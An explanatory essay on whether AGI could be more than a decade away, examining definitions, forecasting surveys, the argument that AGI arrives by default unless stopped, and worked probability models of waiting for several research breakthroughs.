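# Whether AGI Could Still Be a Decade or More Away, and Whether It Will Arrive Unless Someone Stops It

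## What does it mean to say that AGI is far off?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others are trying to build it, and forecasts of when someone will succeed range from 2027 to the middle of the century and beyond. People who expect a long wait point to unsolved technical problems, the rising cost of each improvement, or the chance that funding runs out. Their opponents think ordinary research will solve the remaining problems, and that AGI will arrive unless someone deliberately prevents it. The two camps contradict each other less often than they think, because a person can believe AGI will arrive by default and still expect it to take thirty years.

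### Which AGI?

There is no agreed test for AGI, and small changes in the definition greatly change when it would arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. This is a lower bar than nearly all such work, and it leaves open whether AGI must be able to do physical jobs such as wiring a house. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* that set the bar lower still, so that the best existing models already meet it. Ord would set it higher. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, because hikers can agree that they are below the cloud, and later that they are above it, without ever agreeing on when they entered it.

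The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has mostly stopped using the term AGI and forecasts narrower milestones instead. The earliest is the Automated Coder. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company has one when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone covers one occupation at one kind of firm, and someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, a skill the group calls research taste.

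An AI that also has that skill is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) place this milestone roughly at the point where a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. A SAR might still be poor at law or accounting.

The group's term closest to AGI in the ordinary sense is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) poses this as a thought experiment, asking whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if it were placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.

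The word "could" makes AGI, as defined above, a matter of capability rather than adoption. TED-AI only has to be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power, since there may not be enough chips to run more copies. So the milestone could be reached while nearly everybody still has a job. Replacing workers across the economy is a further step, which depends on chips, laws, customers and managers' patience as well as on what the software can do. Adoption can also run ahead of AGI. By mid-2026, AI companies were already taking in more than $50 billion a year from systems that few people would call general. Somebody who expects offices to look much the same in 2037 is forecasting adoption, and may still think AGI will arrive in 2030.

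Researchers disagree about how quickly AGI would follow once AI can develop AI autonomously. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading laboratories and universities in August and September 2025. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would get better at coding and mathematics and then at AI development, turning from an assistant into an autonomous developer. Their predictions diverged after that point, with the academics more doubtful of explosive growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) to follow quickly once a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists. Someone who thinks a shortage of chips for experiments would slow even a SAR can accept an early date for automated coding and a late one for AGI.

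The best evidence that wording matters comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One group was asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. Another group was asked the same question about every *occupation*, and their forecast reached 50% in 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart.

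Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that the second question requires economic deployment as well as capability. The questionnaire contradicts this, because both questions told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues consider several other explanations, including that some respondents may have ignored this instruction. Also, only the task question asked people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the occupation question followed a series of questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. They do not know which explanation is right. The format of the task question had a smaller effect. Respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. A survey median for "AGI" therefore deserves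 suspicion until one has read the question. But definitions do not explain all the disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, looking at the same data and using the same definition, still reach very different conclusions.

### A timeline is a spread of dates

In this field, a *timeline* is a forecast of when AGI, or some other named milestone, will arrive. A useful timeline is a probability distribution over the possible dates. People usually quote only its median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not, which leaves out most of what matters in a dispute about long delays.

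Suppose Ana and Ben both give a median of 2032 for AGI. Ana thinks current methods will very probably work and is unsure only how many more rounds of training they need, so she puts 40% on 2033 to 2036 and 10% on later years. Ben thinks current methods will either work soon or turn out to lack something basic, so he puts 10% on 2033 to 2036 and 40% on later years. Although their medians are the same, Ben's probability that AGI is more than a decade away is four times Ana's.

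Real distributions look more like Ben's than one might expect. They rise quickly to a peak and then trail off for decades, because AGI can come only so early but could come almost arbitrarily late. Ord's essay reproduces an early-2026 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is one of the best-known advocates of short timelines. Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at the level of top experts peaked in 2028 and had a median of 2030, but it still left a 24% chance for the period after January 2037, more than a decade away. He has since moved to earlier dates. Ord's own distribution, for AI that transforms the world, had a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 years to 100.

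A *slow timeline* is one in which AGI arrives after 2036, ten years or more from December 2026. We use a fixed date because "a decade away" means a later date each year. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said that AI agents would need another decade to work properly, which meant working agents in 2035, not AGI. (He reversed this view two months later.) *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview from July, describes transformative AI as "likely a decade away", which means 2036, just too early to count as a slow timeline.

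Older texts are more misleading because the words "short" and "long" have changed their meaning. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner recalls in *'Long' Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short* (2025) that before ChatGPT came out in 2022, people with short timelines thought very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, while their opponents saw no sign of it in the next 30. She cites an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. That was a bold claim then, but a forecaster who gave only 10% for that date today would be much more sceptical than most.

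### How companies build current systems

Arguments about delay are mostly about whether a particular training method will keep working. The method starts with pretraining, in which a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. A training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right continuation more likely. After trillions of these corrections, the network can produce fluent prose and working code, and it has absorbed many facts. More parameters, data and computing power (*compute*) make it better. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, expects companies to train a new largest-ever model from scratch every year or two, as they get more chips.

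Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards comes next. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. Training then strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Because no person has to mark the work, companies can do this on a vast scale. But the method needs a result to check, and it may take years to learn whether a business strategy or a research direction was good.

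Companies can also use more compute for inference, which means running the model after it has been trained. A model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, and writing more of them often improves the answer, up to a point. A company pays for training once but pays for inference every time somebody uses the model.

An agent is a model inside a program that lets it run code, search the web, open files, look at the results and choose the next step. Small differences in error rate have a large effect on long jobs. If a job takes 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, with no chance to correct itself, it finishes the job about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time. Wiblin thinks something like this explains why coding agents seemed to become useful all at once in late 2025, without visible progress on the deeper deficiencies that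 critics had named. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) treats pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference compute and agent software as the four drivers of progress, and judges that all four were still working in October 2026.

Forecasters can combine these improvements using *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company uses four times as much training compute, and its new algorithms need only a third of the compute for the same result, its effective compute rises twelvefold. A chip shortage would limit training compute. Researchers could still work on better algorithms, though they need chips for their experiments too.

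The other common measure is the *time horizon*, which the evaluation organisation METR made popular. METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve passes through 50%. It doesn't measure how long the model itself takes, and it doesn't mean that the model succeeds half the time on every task of that length. Wiblin reports a rule of thumb from METR that the model always completes about a third of such tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. The people METR times are also new to the code, and an employee who knew it well might need far less time, in some cases perhaps a tenth.

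Turning a time horizon into a date for AGI also requires a guess about how long the horizon must be. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. In the discussion of their December 2025 model, one estimate of the required horizon was around 125 years of human work, which other participants thought absurdly high.

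### Eventually, soon, and unless someone stops it

AGI could be far off for three main reasons. Current methods may be unable to supply some ability that AGI needs, so the field would have to wait for an invention whose timing nobody can predict. Or the methods may keep working with diminishing returns, each gain requiring more chips, power and research than the one before. Or there may be an AI winter, a period of years in which funding for AI and interest in it collapse.

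The default argument, contrary to all of these, is that so much money, talent and computing power is now going into the search for the remaining breakthroughs that somebody will make them unless an intervention, such as a law, a treaty or a company's own pause, prevents it.

Taken literally, the default argument is about whether AGI will arrive, not when. Concluding that it will arrive soon requires an extra premise about the speed of progress, and each argument for a slow timeline is an argument against that premise. For example, someone who thinks AGI needs two more inventions on the scale of the neural network can accept that people will make both, but expect the second in 2055.

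A forecaster may give a late date for AGI because they expect a deliberate slowdown, which is not evidence that AGI is hard to build. Lifland and colleagues assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in their forecasts of November 2026, and Mowshowitz points out that collective action by laboratories or governments would make the timelines longer. Two forecasters can therefore agree on every technical question and still give dates ten years apart, because one of them expects a treaty.

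Sarma and colleagues list a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash and regulatory intervention as possible causes of an AI winter. If regulators caused one by deliberately halting development, that would be the exception the default argument allows for. A winter caused by tighter credit would not count as that exception, since nobody would have meant to stop AGI. But even a winter that began in 2028 and lasted nine years, long enough to delay AGI past 2036, would refute only the claim that AGI will arrive soon, provided that work then resumed.

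## Why do some people think the remaining breakthroughs will come unless someone stops them?

People who believe the default argument usually state it in a sentence or two. Put together from its various versions, it has five premises:

1. General intelligence is physically possible, because human brains have it.
2. A finite list of problems separates current AI from AGI.
3. Problems of this kind have yielded to money, talent and computing power.
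4. The incentives to solve them are very large.
5. Only deliberate restraint would remove those incentives.

If all five are true, people will keep working on the problems until they solve them. Some versions of the argument also include an estimate of how long this will take.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most careful version of this claim without a date, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". A technology is possible in this sense if physical laws and material constraints permit it. Bostrom thinks research funding decisions can speed up or delay a capability, but a neglected one will still arrive eventually, either by a roundabout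 route or because better instruments and understanding have made it so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He repeated the conjecture in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to the reference entry *Technological completion conjecture*.

Bostrom also says how he could be wrong: some capability might be too difficult to reach even with endless effort, or people might never get round to developing it although research in general continued. His condition covers much more than a ban, since research can cease without anyone deciding to stop it. A review of *Superintelligence* on the website Fourmilab lists three things that could keep machines more intelligent than any human from appearing this century: a physical limit on ever-cheaper computing, an economic or social collapse, and a decision to give the technology up. Only the last involves someone choosing to stop it. The claim that AGI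 will come unless someone stops it is therefore stronger than Bostrom's, and it depends on the premise that only restraint can remove the incentives.

"Eventually" can also mean a very long time. People flew hot-air paper lanterns before the year 200, but nobody went up in a balloon until 1783. Suitcases did not get wheels until the 1970s. In a shorter chapter with the same title as his 2009 essay, Bostrom asks people who doubt that radical technologies will ever arrive whether they think the technologies are infeasible or just further off: "Not even in fifty years? Two hundred years? Ten thousand years?" Few people would doubt that the technologies will arrive within ten thousand years, but the conjecture is compatible with a wait of two hundred.

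### What the brain proves

Hardly anyone in AI disputes that the brain is a physical system, or that another physical system could in principle do the same work. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes goes further in *Foom & Doom 1*. He treats the brain as proof that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and he expects AI built on it to be far more powerful than today's and to need far less computing. Even if he is right, the discovery could be forty years away, because a working brain shows that a design exists without revealing what it is, and neuroscientists have already been looking for a long time.

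Some people use evolution to estimate when AGI will arrive. They argue that evolution produced general intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should do it much faster. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who thinks his field puts too much effort into plans that only help if AGI comes within ten years, agrees that engineers will need vastly less time than evolution did. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years, so even a vastly shorter time could be long. He also objects to calling evolution brute force, because it varied designs along many dimensions at once and got rich feedback on each. A company's cheap simulation of evolution might leave out the dimensions that mattered.

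The premise that the list of remaining breakthroughs is finite is just as easy to accept, but it helps just as little in predicting when AGI will arrive. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay by a sceptic, lists only six problems. Its author thinks AGI will take as long as solving them takes, and that nobody can predict how long that will be because basic science is unpredictable.

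Any such list also contains only the problems that people have noticed. Benson-Tilsen debated this with another researcher, Abram Demski, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* An audience member at one of their live debates compared Demski's position to whack-a-mole. Each time Benson-Tilsen names a shortcoming of language models, Demski can suggest a fix, but after enough rounds Demski should expect more shortcomings that neither of them has thought of. Demski accepted the comparison but denied that it weakened his position. He replied that fixing problems one at a time is frightening in AI safety, where the first miss could be fatal, but that a company trying to make AI more capable can keep failing and trying again.

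This is a good reply to anyone who says that AGI will never come. It is weaker against a slow timeline, because even with unlimited attempts, many obstacles could remain and each could take a long time to overcome. Demski's second reply is that AI might take over the work of overcoming them, which depends on how much AI can contribute to AI research.

### How much has effort bought so far?

In 2022 Ross Nordby made one of the boldest cases for drawing strong conclusions from AI's progress so far, in an entry for the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize. He argued that researchers had captured a surprising amount of intelligence with a crude method and little effort. His example was the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all language models. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each word or piece of a word it produces, so however long it is trained, some divisions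 will be too long for it to do in one step. OpenAI's GPT-3 had this limit in 2020 and still wrote working code and passable stories, which led Nordby to ask, not quite seriously, whether the kind of intelligence people care about might be simpler than integer division.

Nordby did not think the transformer was special either. A rival design without its central mechanism apparently performed as well at similar sizes, so he expected other lines of research to take over if one failed. Many advances had started as hunches with no theory behind them, and newcomers could make real contributions within months. This looked to him like a young field with plenty of easy discoveries left. His median estimate for AGI was about 2030, though he did not expect existing transformers to get there.

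In 2022 many people worried that companies would run out of text to train on, but Nordby predicted that researchers would find ways round the shortage. Demski's account of what followed supports that prediction. Pretraining on human writing could at best produce what people can write in quantity. Training on human ratings, which turned a language model into ChatGPT in November 2022, raised the limit to what people can recognise as a good answer. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which arrived with the reasoning models of September 2024, raised it again because a program graded the answers instead of people. Companies had changed their method twice in two years when the old one reached its limits, and Demski says this is a large part of why he came to expect AGI sooner.

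*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports a discussion in which Matthew Barnett makes a similar case. He points out that AI improved quickly at Go, StarCraft, language and mathematics once researchers applied the right approach, often at large scale, and he thinks the ability to act independently could be next. AI has become a good deal better at mathematics since he said so. But his argument leaves out the time it took to find the right approach. Programmers had been writing Go programs since the 1960s, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. That success took a couple of years if one counts from when researchers applied the right approach, but about half a century if one counts from the first programs. A forecast of when AGI will arrive has to include any time still needed to find the right approach.

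Money and computing power do not always produce a missing idea. In 1982 the computer scientist Judea Pearl published belief propagation, a method for working out probabilities when many uncertain facts bear on one another. It could have run on a 1960s mainframe, so a shortage of computers had not held it up. Robert Gallager had published essentially the same method in 1962, as a way of correcting errors in transmitted messages, but it took until 1996 for Radford Neal to notice that the two were the same. A colleague who knew Gallager's work might have led Pearl to the method much sooner. If some of the ideas AGI needs have already been published in other fields, more researchers, human or AI, should find them sooner. The effect of extra effort is much harder to predict if nobody has had those ideas yet.

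Another weakness in Nordby's argument is that nobody knows how much intelligence is left to capture. Benson-Tilsen illustrates this with search engines. Before they existed, a computer could not produce a good poem on request, and afterwards a few keystrokes brought up many. Someone judging only by the screen would have seen an enormous jump in ability, but would have been wrong to conclude that computers were most of the way to writing poetry themselves. The comparison is unfair to language models, which do far more than retrieve text, but it does show that a jump in performance is little evidence of how much distance remains unless one also knows what produced it.

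### A bridge with nothing in its way

Benson-Tilsen mainly objects to a way of thinking he hears in many conversations about AGI. People say that researchers have removed the obstacles between AI and AGI, so AGI could come at any time. He answers that a bridge holds weight because engineers worked out how to make it do so, not merely because nothing is stopping it. If nobody knows how to build AGI, people may be unable to name an obstacle only because nobody has got far enough to run into one.

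He has the same complaint about the claim that AGI needs just one more thing, such as memory or self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself. Eventually somebody publishes a paper with a working version of the missing thing, and the last obstacle seems to be gone, but that version may be less powerful and general than the one people had in mind. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go through self-play. Children also learn by playing with each other, but their play has far more structure than a board game against oneself, and AlphaZero's success does not show that AI is close to learning that way.

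Daniel Kokotajlo replied that for things that grow, the absence of obstacles is a reason to expect success. Farmers bred better animals for thousands of years without knowing about genes, by choosing the animals they liked and letting them reproduce. The analogy has some basis, because engineers do not design a neural network's inner workings piece by piece. *The Problem*, a public statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes modern AI systems as "grown", not designed, although it does so to explain why they are dangerous.

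Benson-Tilsen answers that breeders succeed because they start with animals whose genes are already the product of an immense amount of selection by evolution, so they only have to recombine those genes. AI training has no comparable starting point. He says he would expect AGI substantially sooner if researchers were breeding and mutating computer copies of human brains.

He is right about where the breeders' success comes from, but he may understate what AI companies start with. A model trained on human writing learns from a great deal of optimised material, even if that material is the product of human thought and not the machinery that made it. Progress since he wrote also looks more like growth than bridge-building, because each generation of models has done more useful work than the one before, while a half-built bridge carries no traffic. But growth extends what is already there. Breeders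 have got cows to give several times as much milk as their ancestors, and further breeding is unlikely to produce a cow that flies. The analogy therefore leaves open the earlier question of whether AGI needs abilities that current models lack or only more of the ones they have.

Benson-Tilsen partly accepts one version of the argument, which is that with so many people trying to build AGI, somebody will succeed unless some strong obstacle defeats them all. He calls this "kind of true", but he rejects using it to show that researchers already understand enough. That would be an accounting mistake, because it treats a further discovery as unnecessary on the grounds that somebody else would make it if it were needed. Somebody still has to make the discovery, however long that takes. His objection is therefore mostly to the claim that AGI will come soon, rather than to the claim that it will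 come eventually.

### Putting a date on it

Around the start of 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project set out a way to estimate how long the remaining problems will take. His endpoint was AI that would make algorithms improve about five times as fast as they otherwise would. He judged from past trends that AI had a roughly even chance of reaching the top of the scale on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, by the end of 2025. Such a model would still fall short of his endpoint, so he listed the remaining gaps. Real projects last much longer than the test tasks, give worse feedback and involve much larger codebases, and the AI would also have to become much cheaper or faster than human engineers. He also allowed for gaps he had not thought of.

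For each gap, he estimated how long it would take to cross at the 2024 pace of progress, then adjusted the estimate for growth in computing power and for help from AI along the way. On these estimates, his endpoint seemed quite plausible by the end of 2028, with AGI perhaps a year or so later.

This is a serious argument for "soon", and it makes clear which assumptions a critic should challenge. Lifland himself pointed to the estimates of how long the gaps would take to cross. He said there was little data on this, and that it came nowhere near refuting someone who expected the gaps to take much longer. One critic added that people list something as a gap because no test measures it well, so progress on tests probably overstates progress on the gaps. Lifland also accepted that if AGI needs a new paradigm, a change of basic method on the scale of the language model, then trends on tests are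 little help in predicting when it will arrive. In that case, he suggested looking at how often paradigm shifts happen for a given amount of research.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, grants for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI, and roughly estimates how long their successor would take to arrive. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the expected wait for the next event equals the time since the last one. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so another advance that big should take about nine more years. Modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, is sixteen years old, so an advance of that size should take about sixteen. He puts a 25% chance each on a transformer-sized advance within three years and a deep-learning-sized one within five, which is about as soon as many people expect AGI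 from language models alone.

His figures fit a simple formula. If *T* years have passed since the last such advance, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is *T* / (*T* + *t*). With *T* = 9 and *t* = 3, this gives 9/12, or a 75% chance of waiting more than three years and a 25% chance of an advance sooner. The same formula gives a 9/19, or 47%, chance that the next advance on the scale of the transformer takes more than ten years, and a 16/26, or 62%, chance for one on the scale of deep learning. Alexander is right that needing a new paradigm is no reason to dismiss early AGI. But by the same arithmetic, anyone who is sure that AGI needs one should see about a 50% chance or more that it takes over a decade, and a higher chance still if the next big advance might not be the right one.

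Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than Lindy's Law implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up, which companies have now done. If scaling stops producing progress, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try the proposals they already have, after which progress resumes. The two changes of method that Demski describes make this more believable than it would have been in 2021. But the prediction of a few months assumes that one of the existing proposals works, which is a milder form of Benson-Tilsen's accounting mistake.

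MIRI is less definite about timing than its reputation might suggest. In its 2025 statement it was unwilling to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said it would be "moderately surprised" if this were still two decades away. A forecast of 2040 is consistent with that. MIRI is more confident about what happens afterwards. It calls human extinction the default outcome if governments do not halt development, and its research leaders put the chance above 90% without an aggressive policy response soon. *The Compendium*, by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, has a similar purpose. It collects the arguments behind their view of the race to AGI and sets out what people must do to avoid catastrophe. The date matters less to both groups than to a forecaster, because a government that needs years to act should start early whether AGI is five years away or fifteen.

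Nordby arrived at his early date by asking whether people's beliefs are consistent over time. He recalled that in 2008 he would have guessed 2080 or 2090. AlphaGo moved him to about 2050, and GPT-3 and its successors to about 2030. He challenged anyone who still said 2080 in 2022 to explain why. If recent progress had not surprised them, they should be able to predict the next few years. If it had, their earlier forecast must have been extraordinarily late. This is a fair test, and few sceptics would pass it easily. It shows that many late forecasts came from people who were not keeping track, but it does not show that 2030 is right.

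Demski's description of his own views shows how little these arguments settle. His median estimate for superintelligence was decades away after he talked to Benson-Tilsen, but years away after he talked to Kokotajlo. He had been drifting towards shorter timelines.

### Wanted, funded and stalled

People agree that the incentives to build AGI are large. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper, that human-level AGI has gone in ten years from far-fetched speculation to "a concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations. It is less clear whether large incentives are enough, and whether only restraint can remove them. Societies have deliberately halted some technologies, but others stalled without anyone trying to stop them.

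No power station runs on fusion today, even though no government banned it and many funded it. American funding did shrink when oil became cheap again in the 1980s. Physicists have worked since the early 1950s on controlled fusion, which could provide a nearly inexhaustible source of energy. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had put into it, but the lasers had drawn roughly a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the pellet released.

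Crewed Moon flight, by contrast, stalled after it had already succeeded. Apollo 17 left the Moon in December 1972, and nobody walked there in the following half-century. The United States had cancelled the last three planned landings to save money, and NASA's share of federal spending fell from more than 4% in 1966 to about 1% in the mid-1970s. Officials chose to cancel those flights, but they had no objection to landing on the Moon. If every budget cut counts as deliberate restraint, the premise that only restraint can stop AGI becomes true by definition and useless for prediction.

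AI differs from both in ways that favour the default argument. Most importantly, AI companies already earn large revenues from systems well short of AGI, whereas a reactor that almost works produces no electricity to sell. Apollo had a single customer, the American government, which got most of what it was paying for when it beat the Soviet Union to the Moon in 1969. AI has several rival companies and more than one interested government, so if one gives up, the others carry on. AI experiments are also much faster, which strengthens Demski's point about unlimited retries. A large fusion machine can take decades to plan and build, while an AI researcher can test many ideas on small models in a month.

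Other supposed differences between AI and projects like fusion or Moon landings don't hold up. The brain proves that general intelligence is possible, but the Sun proves that fusion is possible, and Apollo 11 proved that Moon landings are. The eventual reward for AI could be enormous, but cheap fusion would also be worth a fortune to whoever had it. Investors can lose patience with AI too. Its funding collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990, even though no law prohibited AI and researchers wanted thinking machines as much as anyone does now. The premise that only restraint can remove the incentives is therefore false as stated. It is more defensible to say that the incentives will probably last long enough for the remaining breakthroughs to come, which is a forecast about revenue and the cost of further progress.

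Selling unfinished AI may even delay AGI, because it rewards whatever improves the next product, which may not be the discovery AGI requires. Alexander predicts that leading laboratories will not risk pursuing new paradigms as long as scaling still works. If so, the billions now going into AI fund less research into the missing ideas than the totals suggest, and serious research into them will begin only when current methods stop working. Benson-Tilsen similarly thinks that people are distracted now and that some of them will turn to the basic questions once scaling disappoints. For that reason, he has given AGI a higher chance of arriving in 2037 than in 2027.

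## How do people reason to a delay of a decade or more?

Most arguments for a slow timeline rest on a calculation that people rarely write down. They assume certain things must happen before AGI arrives, guess how long each will take, and combine the guesses. Writing out the numbers lets readers see which guesses produce the delay.

### Waiting for three breakthroughs

Suppose AGI needs three more breakthroughs, and researchers cannot begin on one until they have made the one before. Suppose also that breakthroughs come at a constant rate of 0.3 a year, so the chance of making the next one in the coming month is always the same, however long people have been looking. The average wait for each is then 1/0.3, or 3.3 years, and the average wait for all three is 10 years. If λ is the rate, the chance that at least one is still missing after *t* years is

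e^(−λ*t*) × (1 + λ*t* + (λ*t*)²/2).

The three terms in the brackets cover the cases in which researchers have made none, one or two of the breakthroughs by then. With a rate of 0.3 and a wait of ten years, λ*t* is 3, and the formula gives 0.0498 × 8.5, or 42%. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Breakthroughs needed | Rate of each | Chance of still waiting after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
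| One | 0.3 a year | 5% |
| Three, in sequence | 0.3 a year | 42% |
| Five, in sequence | 0.3 a year | 82% |
| Three, in sequence | 0.6 a year | 6% |
| Three, in parallel | 0.3 a year | 14% |
| Three, in sequence | either 0.6 or 0.05 a year, equally likely | 52% |

In the parallel case, different teams work on all three problems from the start. Each team has a 95% chance of succeeding within ten years, so the chance that all three succeed in that time is 0.95 cubed, or 86%. Working on the problems at the same time removes two thirds of the risk of waiting more than ten years.

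In the last case, nobody knows whether the problems are easy or hard. The chance of a long wait is 6% if they are easy and 99% if they are hard, which averages to 52%. A long wait is more likely here than at a known rate of 0.3, even though the two possible rates average 0.325, which is slightly faster. Hard problems can lengthen the wait by decades, far more than the few years that easy ones take off it. If each problem has its own unknown rate, so that some may be easy and others hard, the chance of a long wait rises to 75%, because one hard problem is enough to hold up the whole sequence.

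A slow timeline therefore requires many steps, a fixed order, or serious doubt about the rate. Doubt about the rate is the easiest of these to defend, and even people with early medians have such doubts. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published their separate forecasts for the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its software engineers. Lifland's median was January 2030, but he left a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070, partly to allow for unnoticed limitations of the model. In November, the group moved its forecasts to earlier dates. Alexander's use of Lindy's Law amounts to the same calculation with a single breakthrough and a very uncertain rate. It gives the next transformer-sized advance a 47% chance of taking more than ten years, compared with 5% in the first row of the table.

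Around the start of 2025, in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman described the slowest path to AGI that he could defend without assuming a catastrophe or a deliberate pause. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. On this path, larger models bring smaller gains, reasoning models improve mainly on self-contained problems with clear right answers, and agents keep disappointing people until well after 2030. Fixing these faults takes further advances on the scale of the transformer or the first reasoning models. Such advances come only every few years, so AGI has still not arrived by 2035.

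In Newman's scenario, AI only doubles the speed of the people looking for breakthroughs. He explains the limit with Amdahl's law. If AI makes someone ten times faster at half of their job, they get less than twice as much done, because the other half takes as long as before. But if doubling raises the rate from 0.3 to 0.6 breakthroughs a year, the chance that three breakthroughs take more than ten years falls from 42% to 6%. A slow scenario with this much help from AI therefore has to assume that AGI needs more than three breakthroughs, or that each is harder to find than the last.

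Newman thought he would need to see at least one breakthrough a year to change his mind and expect AGI within three or four years. At one a year, the chance of at least three breakthroughs within four years is 76%, compared with 12% at 0.3 a year.

Parts of the slow scenario have already failed. Newman imagined AI struggling with problems that take people more than a few hours, but the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that AI's time horizon on certain software tasks has doubled about every three to four months since 2024. Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. A constant rate therefore looks doubtful, but faster progress need not mean more frequent breakthroughs, because a company can also improve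 by making better use of its existing methods.

Newman also suggested that progress would concentrate on problems with clear right answers, which is harder to dismiss. He quoted Jack Morris's remark that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, before it could reliably plan a weekend trip to Boston. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic working with its Claude model proved the hypothesis.

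### Ten conditions for 2043

Another approach is to pick a date and list what would have to happen for AGI to arrive by then. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy. They listed ten conditions, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had been met, and multiplied the results.

| Condition | Chance, given the earlier ones |
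|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for it to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and make them in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
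| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The probabilities of the first five conditions alone multiply to about 1%, so the estimate would be very low even without wars, pandemics or regulators.

But this is a forecast of something much more demanding than AGI. The contest defined its target as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to require deployment at scale by 2043. An AI that surpassed people at everything but cost too much to run would not count, and neither would one that could do every office job but no plumbing. If AGI only has to do cognitive work, the conditions about price,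 robots and mass production no longer apply. The first two conditions multiply to 24%, and the five about derailment reduce that to 9%, which is still low but more than twenty times the headline figure. Both authors thought AGI would probably arrive eventually, and Sanders was working at OpenAI.

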